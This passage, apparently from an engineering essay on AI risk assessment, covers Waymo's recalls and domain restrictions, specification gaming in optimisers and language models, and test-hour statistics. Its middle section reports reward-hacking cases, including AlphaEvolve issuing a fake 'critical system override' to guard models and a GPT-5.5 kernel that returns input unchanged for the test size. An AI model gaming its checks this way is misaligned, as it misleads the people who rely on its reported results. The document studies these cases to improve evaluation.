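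Engineers can estimate how much they have yet to discover by counting the surprises that have happened only once. Suppose a fleet records 10,000 unusual events and sorts them into kinds, and 40 of the kinds have a single example. A formula named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing puts the chance that the next event is of a new kind at about

40 / 10,000 = 0.4 per cent.

The estimate holds only while the cars, software and roads stay much the same. A new city or software release creates new surprises, and the old count does little to predict how many.

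Restricting the domain removes even the hazards that nobody has discovered, whereas a repair removes only a hazard that someone has found. A ban on freeway driving, for example, removes every freeway hazard, but the cars can no longer use freeways.

### Leaving the domain unnoticed

Distribution shift, the difference between training data and conditions in use, makes it hard for a learned component to detect the edge of its domain. The delivery drone that Senczyszyn and colleagues tested shows the effect on performance. It flew well in still air but often failed in a strong wind. A person who did that badly would probably notice, but a neural network often gives no sign that it is failing.

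The reason lies partly in how a typical classifier reports confidence. Suppose a network has learned to label road surfaces as "dry" or "wet", and its training pictures included no deep floods. For each picture it computes a score for each label, then turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Shown a flooded underpass, it might score "wet" at 4 and "dry" at 1. The usual formula gives "wet" a probability of

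e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹) ≈ 0.95.

The network had no "neither" option, so the 95 per cent means only that the picture looks much more like the wet roads than the dry ones. If a less familiar picture doubles both scores, from 4 and 1 to 8 and 2, the probability rises above 99 per cent. The network's confidence can therefore rise as pictures become less like those in its training data.

Engineers can add a separate monitor that compares each input with the training data and raises an alarm when they differ too much. Because strange scenes are rare, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is strange, and the monitor catches 95 per cent of strange scenes but wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary ones. In a million scenes, it will catch 95 of the 100 strange ones and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real. If the car pulls over at every alarm, it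 will obstruct traffic, but if engineers make the monitor less sensitive, it will miss more strange scenes, such as floods.

A car's operational design domain (ODD) can differ from the range of conditions in its training data. A company may have thousands of pictures of flooded streets and still forbid its cars to enter them. A road crew may also close a lane in a way that no training picture shows, on a street that is well inside the ODD. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs would miss the flood but flag the road works, even though the car is allowed to drive there. Checking the ODD therefore requires other sources, such as weather forecasts, maps and lists of planned closures.

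### School buses

Waymo has the longest public record of operating within a stated domain and revising it. It runs driverless taxis in 15 U.S. metropolitan areas and must report safety defects to NHTSA, along with what it did about them. Between December 2025 and June 2026, it decided on or filed three recalls over how its cars drove. Because Waymo owns the cars and can change their software remotely, it can carry out a recall without bringing them to a garage.

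The school-bus case began with a software release on 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Drivers in Texas, as in other states, must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. On 22 September a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for such a bus and then drove on too early. Waymo's monitoring detected this, and the company later identified it as the first known case.

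The regulator, NHTSA, learned of the problem from a news report that showed a Waymo car in Atlanta, also on 22 September, driving around the front of a stopped bus close to children who were getting off. It opened an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA staff noted that the fleet was covering about two million miles a week and judged that earlier cases were likely.

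Waymo described the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature to stop the cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. The August release changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. As a result, it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and it moved the car.

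A safe scenario thus became unsafe even though no road, bus or rule had changed. A list of known safe scenarios is therefore valid for only one version of the software, and engineers have to recheck it after each update, including the parts the update wasn't meant to affect.

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while studying a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses. On 30 October the company decided not to wait for its next regular release, and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It listed no restriction on where or when the cars could run in the meantime. A restriction would have been disruptive, since school buses use ordinary streets on every school day. Waymo knew of 12 police citations for the behaviour and no collisions.

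The Austin school district reported that five of the violations it recorded came after a reassuring letter from Waymo dated 5 November, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet. These five are weak evidence against the fix, because some cars didn't get it until 17 November.

A case on 12 January 2026 is more informative. On a clear, dry morning in Austin, as NTSB investigators found, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus too, and nobody crashed. The car had stopped correctly and had even asked for help, so repairing the August fault could not have prevented this. (The investigators' account is still preliminary.)

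In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to establish whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo finished the update. The incidents may still have become less frequent, because the period after the repair was much longer. About nine weeks passed between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the repair, and about fifty between the repair and the query. If 60 per cent of the incidents fell in the longer period, the weekly rate would have dropped by nearly three-quarters, before allowing for summer holidays or a larger fleet. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

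Still, the cars were supposed to remain stopped whenever a bus had its stop arm out, and they didn't. The update probably fixed one cause of the behaviour and left others. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* says that NHTSA's query is meant to identify what caused the later incidents.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected that the road might be impassable, but the car slowed down and drove into the water.

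The software had flagged the water, so this was not a case of unnoticed distribution shift. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might slow for a flooded lane without stopping. The weakness was in this response, so a better detector would not have helped.

The same day, Waymo narrowed its "approved scope of operation", its version of the ODD, to exclude conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. It did this for all 3,791 vehicles through weather-related controls and map changes. Four days later, its safety board decided on a recall. When Waymo filed the report in May, it was still developing the permanent remedy, and NHTSA told it to submit an amended report describing one.

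The narrower domain did not keep the cars out of floodwater. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that another car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, and during May the company suspended service in Atlanta and four Texas cities. During heavy rain in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 November, one car blocked a flooded junction and another sat disabled in floodwater near a freeway, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Waymo paused service there at about 11 a.m., after the streets had begun to flood.

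Five days later, the company acted on the forecast of more storms and very high tides. After talking to the city over several days, it suspended its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, the Los Angeles Times reported. It gave no date for resuming. Stopping early is the sounder use of a domain limit when conditions change during a journey, because a car already on a low-lying street when the water rises may have no safe way out. Stopping every car in the region avoids having to predict which streets will flood, but it also leaves people without a service on streets that stay dry.

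### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. The company reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into a construction zone on 11 April 2026, and that five more did the same on 19 April. The closures were planned in advance, so a good list of road works could have kept the cars away. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' handling of closures.

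On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a freeway closure and entered lanes where crews were working. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or may have wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. The next day the company restricted freeway driving again, this time until it had identified and dealt with the root causes.

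The fact that seven cars were affected on one day fits a systematic failure. Cars with the same software are likely to misread a row of cones in the same way, whereas a human driver who misreads it is usually the only one to do so.

On 8 June, Waymo decided to recall the 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. On 16 June, it began installing new software that was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ability to help. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, and by September it had extended the service to Miami and Austin.

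On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it.

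California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, for testing as well as for passengers. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. The department stressed that the new incidents came after an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrections, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates that its corrective actions work, and was still in force on 23 November.

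Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and has long cited a rate of serious crashes much lower than that of human drivers. It also withdrew from freeways in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority, while continuing to test with specialists behind the wheel. Its taxis still make more than half a million trips a week on surface streets.

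The absence of collisions is some evidence of safety. The cars' ability to detect and avoid people and objects is separate from their ability to recognise a closed lane, and it may well have protected the workers. But the sample is small. Waymo's filing and the DMV's statement describe 16 cars entering construction zones, and even if one entry in twenty led to a collision, there would be a 44 per cent chance (0.95¹⁶) of seeing none in 16.

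The method did allow a fast response. Waymo noticed most of these hazards within days, restricted operation within a day of the flood and of the May freeway incidents, and changed the software of thousands of cars in about two weeks. A maker of ordinary cars could hardly match that speed. The restrictions were also more dependable than the repairs. A car kept off freeways can't enter a freeway construction zone, but similar incidents followed the repairs in all three cases. The limits that worked best were those a company could enforce from outside the car, such as closing a type of road or stopping service for a storm.

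These cases offer little support for Williams and Yampolskiy's claim that intelligence and creativity put AI beyond traditional risk analysis. School buses, floods and road works are foreseeable driving situations, and the cars found no ingenious route to a goal. The cases fit better with Kroll and colleagues' view that AI is not so resistant to ordinary assessment. But ordinary assessment was hard here because it meant checking how a great many reasonable rules interact in software that changes every few weeks.

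### One safety aim against another

Waymo attributed the May incidents to its software giving undue priority to avoiding other hazards. Avoiding hazards and staying out of construction zones are both good rules, but a car may have to break one to follow the other.

This can happen, for example, with a hypothetical planner that multiplies the chance of a bad outcome on each possible path by a penalty and takes the path with the lowest total. A van ahead is braking, and staying in lane carries a 2 per cent chance of a collision, with a penalty of 100. The next lane has cones along it. The software estimates a 30 per cent chance that this lane is closed, and the penalty for entering a closed lane is 5.

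Stay in lane: 0.02 × 100 = 2

Move between the cones: 0.30 × 5 = 1.5

The car drives into the construction zone to avoid the van. Better recognition would prevent this, because the second figure rises to 4.5 at 90 per cent certainty that the lane is closed. Raising the penalty from 5 to 20 would also prevent it, because the second figure would then be 6. Waymo's remedy included both kinds of change, although its real software is certainly far more complicated than this.

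With both changes made, entering the closed lane costs 0.90 × 20 = 18. If a lorry jackknifes ahead and the chance of a collision in the car's own lane jumps to 15 per cent, staying there costs 15. The planner therefore keeps the car in its lane, even if the closed lane happens to be empty and would have been the better escape, which is the reverse of the old error. A planner that can also brake early will often avoid this choice, which is one good reason to slow down near cones.

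The school-bus fault had the same structure. Keeping out of a bus's way is considerate and usually safer, but when the bus had its stop arm out, doing so prevented the car from staying still while children crossed, which was more important. Waymo again fixed the fault by reordering the two aims.

Engineers who check requirements one at a time can easily miss such conflicts, because each rule passes its own test. They have to look for scenes in which two rules conflict, and 30 rules make 435 pairs. A conflict may also arise only after they have checked. The rule about priority vehicles had done no harm until a change elsewhere in the software made it apply to a car that was correctly waiting for a school bus.

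## Systems that meet their objective in unforeseen ways

Waymo's engineers wrote the rules that came into conflict, so they could trace each conflict by studying their own software. A system that searches or learns can go wrong even with a single objective, by scoring well on it in a way that defeats its purpose. Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking when the score is a reward used in training. It best supports Williams and Yampolskiy's claim about creativity, because the system finds a way to meet its objective that its designers didn't foresee.

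### How a search finds the flaw

An optimiser is a program that produces many candidate solutions, scores them and builds on the best. Its designer can rarely score the real purpose, such as stopping an aircraft safely, so the designer picks a measurable proxy, like the peak force on the aircraft, and usually calculates it in a simulator. The optimiser then tries many candidates that no engineer would bother with. It selects only by score, so if a flaw in the proxy or the simulator gives a few bad candidates high scores, it keeps them and tries variations on them, some of which exploit the flaw even better.

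In an invented example, software controls the brakes on a cable that stops a 20-tonne aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft's hook breaks under a force above 600 kilonewtons (kN). An optimiser selects the program with the lowest recorded peak force among those that stop the aircraft in time. The simulator stores force as a 16-bit number in units of 10 newtons, so the count restarts from zero after 65,535 (about 655 kN), and a slightly larger force is recorded as near zero.

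| Braking program | True peak force | In units of 10 newtons | Recorded peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 400 kN | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Late | 550 kN | 55,000 | 55,000 |
| Violent | 1,311 kN | 131,100 | 28 |

The violent program's force goes past the top of the counter twice, which leaves

131,100 − 2 × 65,536 = 28.

It gets by far the best score, and it would tear off the hook.

Such a flaw can go unnoticed for years when people design the systems. Suppose one candidate design in 10,000 brakes hard enough, and by the right amount, to benefit from the rollover. An engineer who tries 20 designs has a 0.2 per cent chance of finding one, whereas an automated search that tries 100,000 will find about ten and rank them first.

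*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that in 1997 Robert Feldt expected a long search for good aircraft braking software, but almost at once found programs that seemed nearly perfect, even for heavy bombers. The programs produced forces so large that the simulator's force value rolled over to zero, which the simulator treated as no stress on the aircraft.

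### Cases from evolution and games

Lehman and colleagues gathered 32 such stories about evolutionary algorithms, which copy designs with random changes and keep the ones that score best. Karl Sims, for example, hoped simulated creatures would evolve ways to walk, so he rewarded them for their average speed over ten seconds. He got tall, rigid creatures that gained speed by falling over. Lehman and colleagues point out that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than achieving the goal.

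A candidate can also change the scoring. One project evolved repairs for faulty software and compared each program's output with correct answers kept in files. Perfect scores suddenly appeared throughout the population, although the programs were clearly still broken. One of them had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code gave full marks when there were no answers to compare against.

Loopholes can arise in tests on real hardware as well as in simulators. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe a computer search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, built from ten transistors. The computer tested every candidate on real hardware. Oscillation almost never arises by chance in such circuits, so Layzell also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was only noise, to give the search somewhere to start. This reward created a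 loophole that let some circuits score well without oscillating stably. They used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from nearby computers. Those signals stayed steady enough during the two-millisecond test, but an oscilloscope showed that the circuits' output was weak and its frequency kept changing.

In a well-known case, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018, *Back to Basics*) evolved neural networks to play the Atari game Q\*bert. One network finished the first level and then jumped between platforms, apparently at random. For reasons the researchers didn't know, the game didn't advance to the next level, the platforms blinked, and the score climbed to nearly a million. The previous record was about 24,000. The same network scored low in 22 of 30 evaluation runs with different starting conditions.

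Williams and Yampolskiy overstate what appears to be the same episode when they say that an AI managed to "directly modify its score" instead of acting within the game. The network only chose joystick moves, like any other player, and the game's own code added the points. A barrier that confined the network to permitted actions would therefore not have prevented the exploit.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, applies the same kind of search to computer code. A language model rewrites programs, an evaluator supplied by the user scores them, and the best go back to the model for further changes. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on several. They also observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve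 exploited weaknesses in how they had set up a problem.

Some of the weak evaluators checked a condition only at selected points. Suppose a problem requires a curve that never falls below zero, and the evaluator checks it only at whole numbers. The curve cos(2πx) passes because it equals 1 at every whole number, although it falls to −1 halfway between them. If negative values help the score, a search will tend to find curves that are negative between the checked points.

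Other weaknesses came from using a cheap language model as part of the test. In one game, AlphaEvolve had to write a program that identifies a hidden mathematical function. The program could pay to ask simple questions of a model that knew the function and had been told not to reveal it. Certain phrasings led the model to name the function, and the best programs became those that got it to do so fastest. Georgiev and colleagues then restricted the model to answering yes or no. This worked better, but the model often gave wrong answers, so the final program was still less reliable than they had hoped.

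A more extreme case came from a logic puzzle in which three doors hid prizes of $0, $100 and $110, and three cheap language models played guards who lied or told the truth according to fixed rules. Within minutes AlphaEvolve found questions that should have won $110 every time, but they won only $83 on average because the models couldn't follow convoluted wording. After trying some honest rephrasing, AlphaEvolve produced a message that announced a "critical system override" and ordered the guard to tell the truth, which won $110 every time. The notes it generated include the line "we attack the framework of the simulation itself". Reading these notes would have revealed the exploit, but the other searches described so far left no such explanation.

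An evaluator can also measure less than its designers want even when the system does not cheat. For a problem about tiling a square grid, the researchers asked for a method that works on grids of every size, but scored it only on sizes that are perfect squares, such as 25 or 36. AlphaEvolve found a method that was optimal for every perfect square but erratic for other sizes.

### Code for graphics processors

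A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI. Several groups have trained or prompted language models to write faster kernels, scoring the kernels on correctness and speed. The models can be general-purpose, but the task is narrow and success looks easy to measure.

The speed of GPU programs has proved hard to measure correctly. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a model trained to speed up such programs. The timer covered only the processor's main queue of work, so some of the model's programs moved work into other queues. Others reduced the size of the problem or reused stored answers. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six types of exploit, including running a new kernel but discarding its result and using something else.

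*Kevin* (2025), about another model trained to write kernels, offers an explanation for some of this. Early versions used a small language model that often copied the reference program it was supposed to improve. When a model can't yet write a correct kernel, copies may be the only attempts that earn any reward, so training reinforces copying. The researchers switched to a more capable model, but it still sped up the easy operations and left the important ones unchanged. Greater skill can therefore reduce gaming by making the real goal achievable, but the incentive to game the reward remains.

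In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a particularly clear exploit by GPT-5.5, a general model from OpenAI. The task was to speed up ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. All the test inputs lay between 0 and 1, so the correct output was identical to the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether the input had the size used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. The kernel passed and was measured at 374 times the speed of PyTorch, the standard software for the task.

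Zhang and colleagues then added hidden tests with larger, smaller and negative numbers, and compared the kernels with a faster PyTorch setting available on modern chips. GPT-5.5's kernels averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed on the original measure, but only 0.88 times on the new one. The hidden tests affected 11.6 per cent of problems, but most of the fall came from the fairer comparison. The slower PyTorch setting had therefore inflated the original average more than the exploits had.

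In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA (2026) ran an AI agent on 235 kernel problems and flagged 14.5 per cent of its submissions for reward hacking. They had already discarded problems whose definitions allowed loopholes.

### What a hazard list leaves out

A HAZOP team looks for deviations from what a system should do, and specification gaming may show none. In the aircraft example, the brakes, the cable and the computer all work, and the recorded force is far lower than anyone hoped for. The guide word "more" would rightly lead the team to ask whether the force could be too high, but if they check the simulator, they will find the low recorded force of 28. FMEA has a similar difficulty with the braking program, because no part of it has failed.

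STPA works better because it starts from losses, so its table of unsafe control actions would include "brakes too hard" regardless of which program the search produced. It is less useful for a kernel-writing model because such a model, like the molecule designer, has too many possible outputs to list.

The older methods become more useful when engineers apply them to the scoring system. An FMEA of the software-repair project could have listed the answer file as a part, "missing" as a failure and "every program gets full marks" as the effect. An engineer could write that row without imagining that a program would delete the file. The same analysis would cover numbers too large to store and work that continues after the timer stops. This fits Kroll and colleagues' view that ordinary assessment can accomplish a lot with AI. FMEA helps less when a proxy works as designed but measures the wrong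 thing, as speed did for Sims's falling creatures.

### Designs that engineers can't explain

Many narrow systems are design tools that play no further part once they have produced an object, so engineers can test the object without understanding the search behind it. Lehman and colleagues report that one evolved lens system performed twice as well as earlier designs but included a lens more than 20 metres thick. The formal specification allowed this, but anyone looking at the drawing would have rejected it. Another program evolved tables, scoring them for a flat top, stability and low weight. Someone built one, and it stayed in use for nearly two decades.

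Engineers have used machine-learning models to lay out radio chips, and the resulting patterns of metal can look random even to a specialist. Such a chip still has to pass simulation, the factory's design rules and measurements on the manufactured part. Those tests show that it works in the conditions tested. Engineers also know why a familiar design works, so they can choose the test conditions most likely to make it fail.

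Layzell's evolved circuits show why it matters to know how a system meets its objective. Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators that came within 1 per cent of the target frequency. But replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent, and the circuits did not oscillate in a detailed simulation. Some of the oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Bird and Layzell could not establish exactly how the circuits worked.

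Ordinary qualification tests vary the parts, the temperature and the power supply, so they would probably have caught most of these weaknesses. But the circuit that stopped with the soldering iron also failed if the computer set its switches in a different order, which few testers would think to vary. It would therefore make sense to test more samples of an opaque design than of a familiar one, over a wider range of conditions, and some of the time saved in design will go into testing.

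### Closing the loopholes

Researchers usually respond to an exploit by improving the objective. Sims gave his creatures time to fall before measuring their speed, so they could no longer score by falling over. Other repairs created new loopholes. Krcah wanted creatures that jumped, and first rewarded the maximum height of their centre of gravity, but this sometimes favoured tall towers that stood still. The next version rewarded the height of the block that had started lowest. It produced pole-shaped creatures with heavy heads, which toppled over, swung their feet into the air and scored nearly ten times better.

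One safeguard is a score that underestimates the candidate when it is inexact. When AlphaEvolve looked for the largest object that could pass through a winding corridor, Georgiev and colleagues estimated the best result at 1.84 units of volume but claimed only 1.81, which they could guarantee. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also uses AlphaEvolve, leaves mathematicians to design scores that reflect the intended mathematics. That is reasonable in a field with exact definitions, but nobody has an equally exact definition of, for example, a safe landing.

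A hard constraint rejects a candidate however well it scores otherwise. In a problem about arranging points, Georgiev and colleagues gave a score of minus infinity if two points came too close together, so that rounding errors couldn't produce a false success. For the aircraft, a cap on brake pressure would exclude the program that brakes violently, even if the force calculation stayed broken. A cap on recorded force would be useless, because the flaw corrupts that number. Hard limits can also slow a search, since a candidate that narrowly misses scores the same as one that misses by a lot.

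Checks are more dependable when they are independent of the design being tested. *TritonRL* (2025) warns that checks on the form of the code miss subtler exploits, such as passing the work to existing software. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) therefore runs each kernel inside a complete AI system and measures the speed and accuracy of the whole. If a kernel hides work in another queue, the delay shows up in the total time or the answers come out wrong. In some of Layzell's earlier experiments, the check was not independent, because certain circuits used the oscilloscope measuring them as part of their electrical path and stopped working when he unplugged it.

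Mathematics allows the strictest check, a formal proof that a computer can verify, though even this establishes only the statement that somebody wrote down. For one three-dimensional problem, other AI tools turned AlphaEvolve's construction into such a proof. The four-dimensional proof was too difficult for the tools, so the mathematicians had to check it by hand.

Williams and Yampolskiy suggest a tripwire that deactivates an AI if its score is much higher than expected. A tripwire would have stopped the Q\*bert network and the ReLU kernel, and Feldt in effect applied one when he distrusted his perfect results. For kernels, the tripwire can be set at the shortest time in which a chip could do the required work, which Lin and colleagues calculate from the amount of arithmetic and data involved. A kernel that appears to run faster than this has almost certainly skipped some of the work, unless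 the calculation is wrong.

An alarm for unusually high scores misses exploits that produce plausible scores. The false system override in the guard puzzle won $110, exactly what a perfect honest strategy would have won. A genuine result can also set off the alarm. One evolved program seemed too short to solve its problem, so the experimenters expected a bug, but it gave the right answer in every possible case. An alarm from a design tool should therefore prompt an investigation, which may lead to a discovery. If the system controls machinery, it is safer to stop it before investigating.

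Developers may also be reluctant to look for loopholes in their own systems. Williams and Yampolskiy note that a learner prevented from reward hacking will get a lower reward, so closing a loophole makes the published figures worse. Zhang and colleagues published corrected figures for other companies' models, which is easier than publishing corrections for one's own.

### Simulators and early catches

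These cases come from simulators, benchmarks and laboratories, and researchers caught them before anyone relied on the results. Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, so it shows that gaming occurs in many kinds of task, but not how often. NVIDIA's 14.5 per cent is a rate, but it comes from an agent constantly pushed to improve one number.

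Researchers can report only the exploits they notice. Feldt's programs aroused suspicion because they were almost perfect. If the simulator had understated the force by only a tenth, the best program might have looked like good engineering. The ReLU kernel passed a widely used test but would have given wrong answers to any user whose input was the right size and contained negative numbers.

Some exploits stop working outside the simulator, and others become dangerous. Sims also evolved swimming creatures that gained speed from errors in the simulated physics, and in real water they would only have twitched. The braking software, by contrast, would have wrecked a real aircraft. Williams and Yampolskiy argue that a bug that is amusing in an experiment would be dangerous in a vehicle or an industrial control system. Their argument is sound, but none of the cases here is an accident of that kind,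 so they are much better evidence that systems find such exploits than that the exploits often cause harm.

The danger probably depends most on how people check the search's results before using them. A company developing aircraft brakes would test them on a real cable with a dead weight before risking a pilot. But if a company lets an AI system rewrite its kernels every night, the only checks may be the automatic tests that the search has been trying to pass.

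## What testing can prove about rare failures

A test can miss a serious fault even when no search is being used to get past it, because it covers a limited number of hours or miles. The rarer a failure has to be, the longer a system must run without one before engineers can claim that it meets its target, which can take thousands of years for the most critical equipment.

### Failure-free hours

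The safety integrity levels in IEC 61508 limit how often a safety function may fail when needed if it acts only occasionally, like the reactor's shutdown relays. If it acts continuously, like control of the coolant valve, they limit its dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Upper limit | Failure-free hours needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | One in 100,000 hours | 300,000 |
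| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | One in 1 million hours | 3 million |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | One in 10 million hours | 30 million |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | One in 100 million hours | 300 million |

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives traffic lights as an example of level 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls as an example of level 4.

The last column comes from a short calculation. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, engineers rule out any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest value they can't rule out is the one for which

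(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p. So

p ≈ 3/n.

To show with 95% confidence that a controller fails less than once in 10 million hours, engineers need about three times that many hours without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The test would take 30 million hours, or 3,400 years, but a thousand identical controllers running day and night could finish it in about 3.4 years. If one of them fails during the test, the multiplier rises from 3 to 4.7 and the test grows to 47 million hours.

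Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph around the clock would take twelve and a half years to drive that far. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent, rather than just showing that it is below some limit, would require observing about 96 deaths, which at the same rate would take 8.8 billion miles.

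In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) start from the rule that a catastrophic failure should not happen in the whole working life of an aircraft type. They translate this into about one failure per billion flight hours, or around 115,000 years of flying. They also think the public may want driverless cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. On Kalra and Paddock's figures, showing that driverless cars have a death rate 100 times lower would take 27.5 billion miles of driving without a death.

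Learned components start with much higher error rates than these. The National Academies note that a 5 per cent error rate counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The figures aren't quite comparable, because a car sees the same object many times, so misreading one image need not cause a dangerous failure. But repeated looks help much less when the error is systematic.

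### Ultra-reliable software

Engineers have looked for alternatives to these long tests. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that none of the statistical alternatives would work for software that must fail less than about once in 10 million hours. Their paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, came out long before neural networks controlled anything important, but its argument applies to any program.

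Developers can try to estimate how rarely a system will fail by extrapolating from earlier failures. They fix each fault as it appears and fit a curve to the lengthening times between failures. But near the target failure rate, the next failure may be millions of hours away, so they must either wait for it or trust a part of the curve for which they have no data.

Another hope was to combine several moderately reliable programs. Suppose two versions each fail in one hour out of 30,000. If they fail independently, both fail in the same hour once in 900 million hours, and engineers can check each version alone in about 90,000 hours. This shorter testing is enough only if the failures are independent, an assumption that Knight and Leveson's experiment had already contradicted. To measure how often the two versions fail together, engineers would have to test the pair for about as long as a single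 program with the same reliability target.

Butler and Finelli's conclusion is about measurement and doesn't rule out ultra-reliable software, which probably exists. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that authorities certify airliners to the one-in-a-billion standard and that the safety record justifies doing so. Aircraft makers meet that standard by examining how the software was designed and built, as well as by testing it. A learned component offers much less to examine, so the case for its reliability depends more on test results, the kind of evidence Butler and Finelli showed to be too weak.

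### What a clean record assumes

The rule of three assumes that the software stays the same, that test conditions match conditions in use, and that the trials are independent. These assumptions are all hard to meet for a driverless taxi fleet.

Software updates limit how many miles any one version accumulates. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites 170.7 million driverless miles for Waymo in four metropolitan areas by the end of 2025, and Waymo later reported 262.7 million for the same areas by June 2026. At that rate of about 3.5 million miles a week, Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would take a year and a half, and Waymo would have changed its software many times in that period.

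A release that stays in service for six weeks covers about 21 million miles. If its cars have no serious crash, the upper limit on the rate is one per 7 million miles. That is below the human average for serious injuries, but 21 million miles is far too few to compare deaths. Engineers can reasonably argue that miles driven on older releases still count for something, because most of the code hasn't changed. How much they count is a judgement about the code, and the release that led Waymo's cars to drive past school buses is a reason not to give them too much weight.

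New territory changes the conditions. The cities in Waymo's crash comparison have no appreciable snowfall, for example. Suppose a car has one serious failure per 10 million miles on clear roads and one per 100,000 miles in snow. A fleet could drive 30 million clean miles in Phoenix without any sign of the second figure. If the company then moves the cars to a city where 5 per cent of the miles are snowy, the overall rate is

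0.95 × (1 in 10 million) + 0.05 × (1 in 100,000) ≈ 6 in 10 million,

or six times the rate in Phoenix.

The trips are probably not independent, because cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake, as Waymo's did at the freeway closures. A thousand trips through one junction in similar traffic may provide only as much evidence as a few independent trips.

Bloomfield and Rushby add that testers must choose cases at random from an accurate picture of real use, reproduce the real environment, and be able to tell whether the system passed each case. The last condition is easy to overlook. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare tyre. A test record may therefore show no failures only because nobody noticed the hidden ones.

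### Starting from prior confidence

Aircraft engineers who have examined a design closely don't have to rely on testing alone. They can use conservative Bayesian inference to combine their earlier confidence in the design with the test results. They begin with a probability that the system has no dangerous faults, which they have to justify from the way it was built. If it does have faults, they assume nothing about how often it fails, and use whichever failure rate gives the most pessimistic forecast.

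Suppose they are 95 per cent confident that the system is free of faults, and it then runs for n hours without failing. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have survived those n hours. The chance that the system also survives the next 10n hours is

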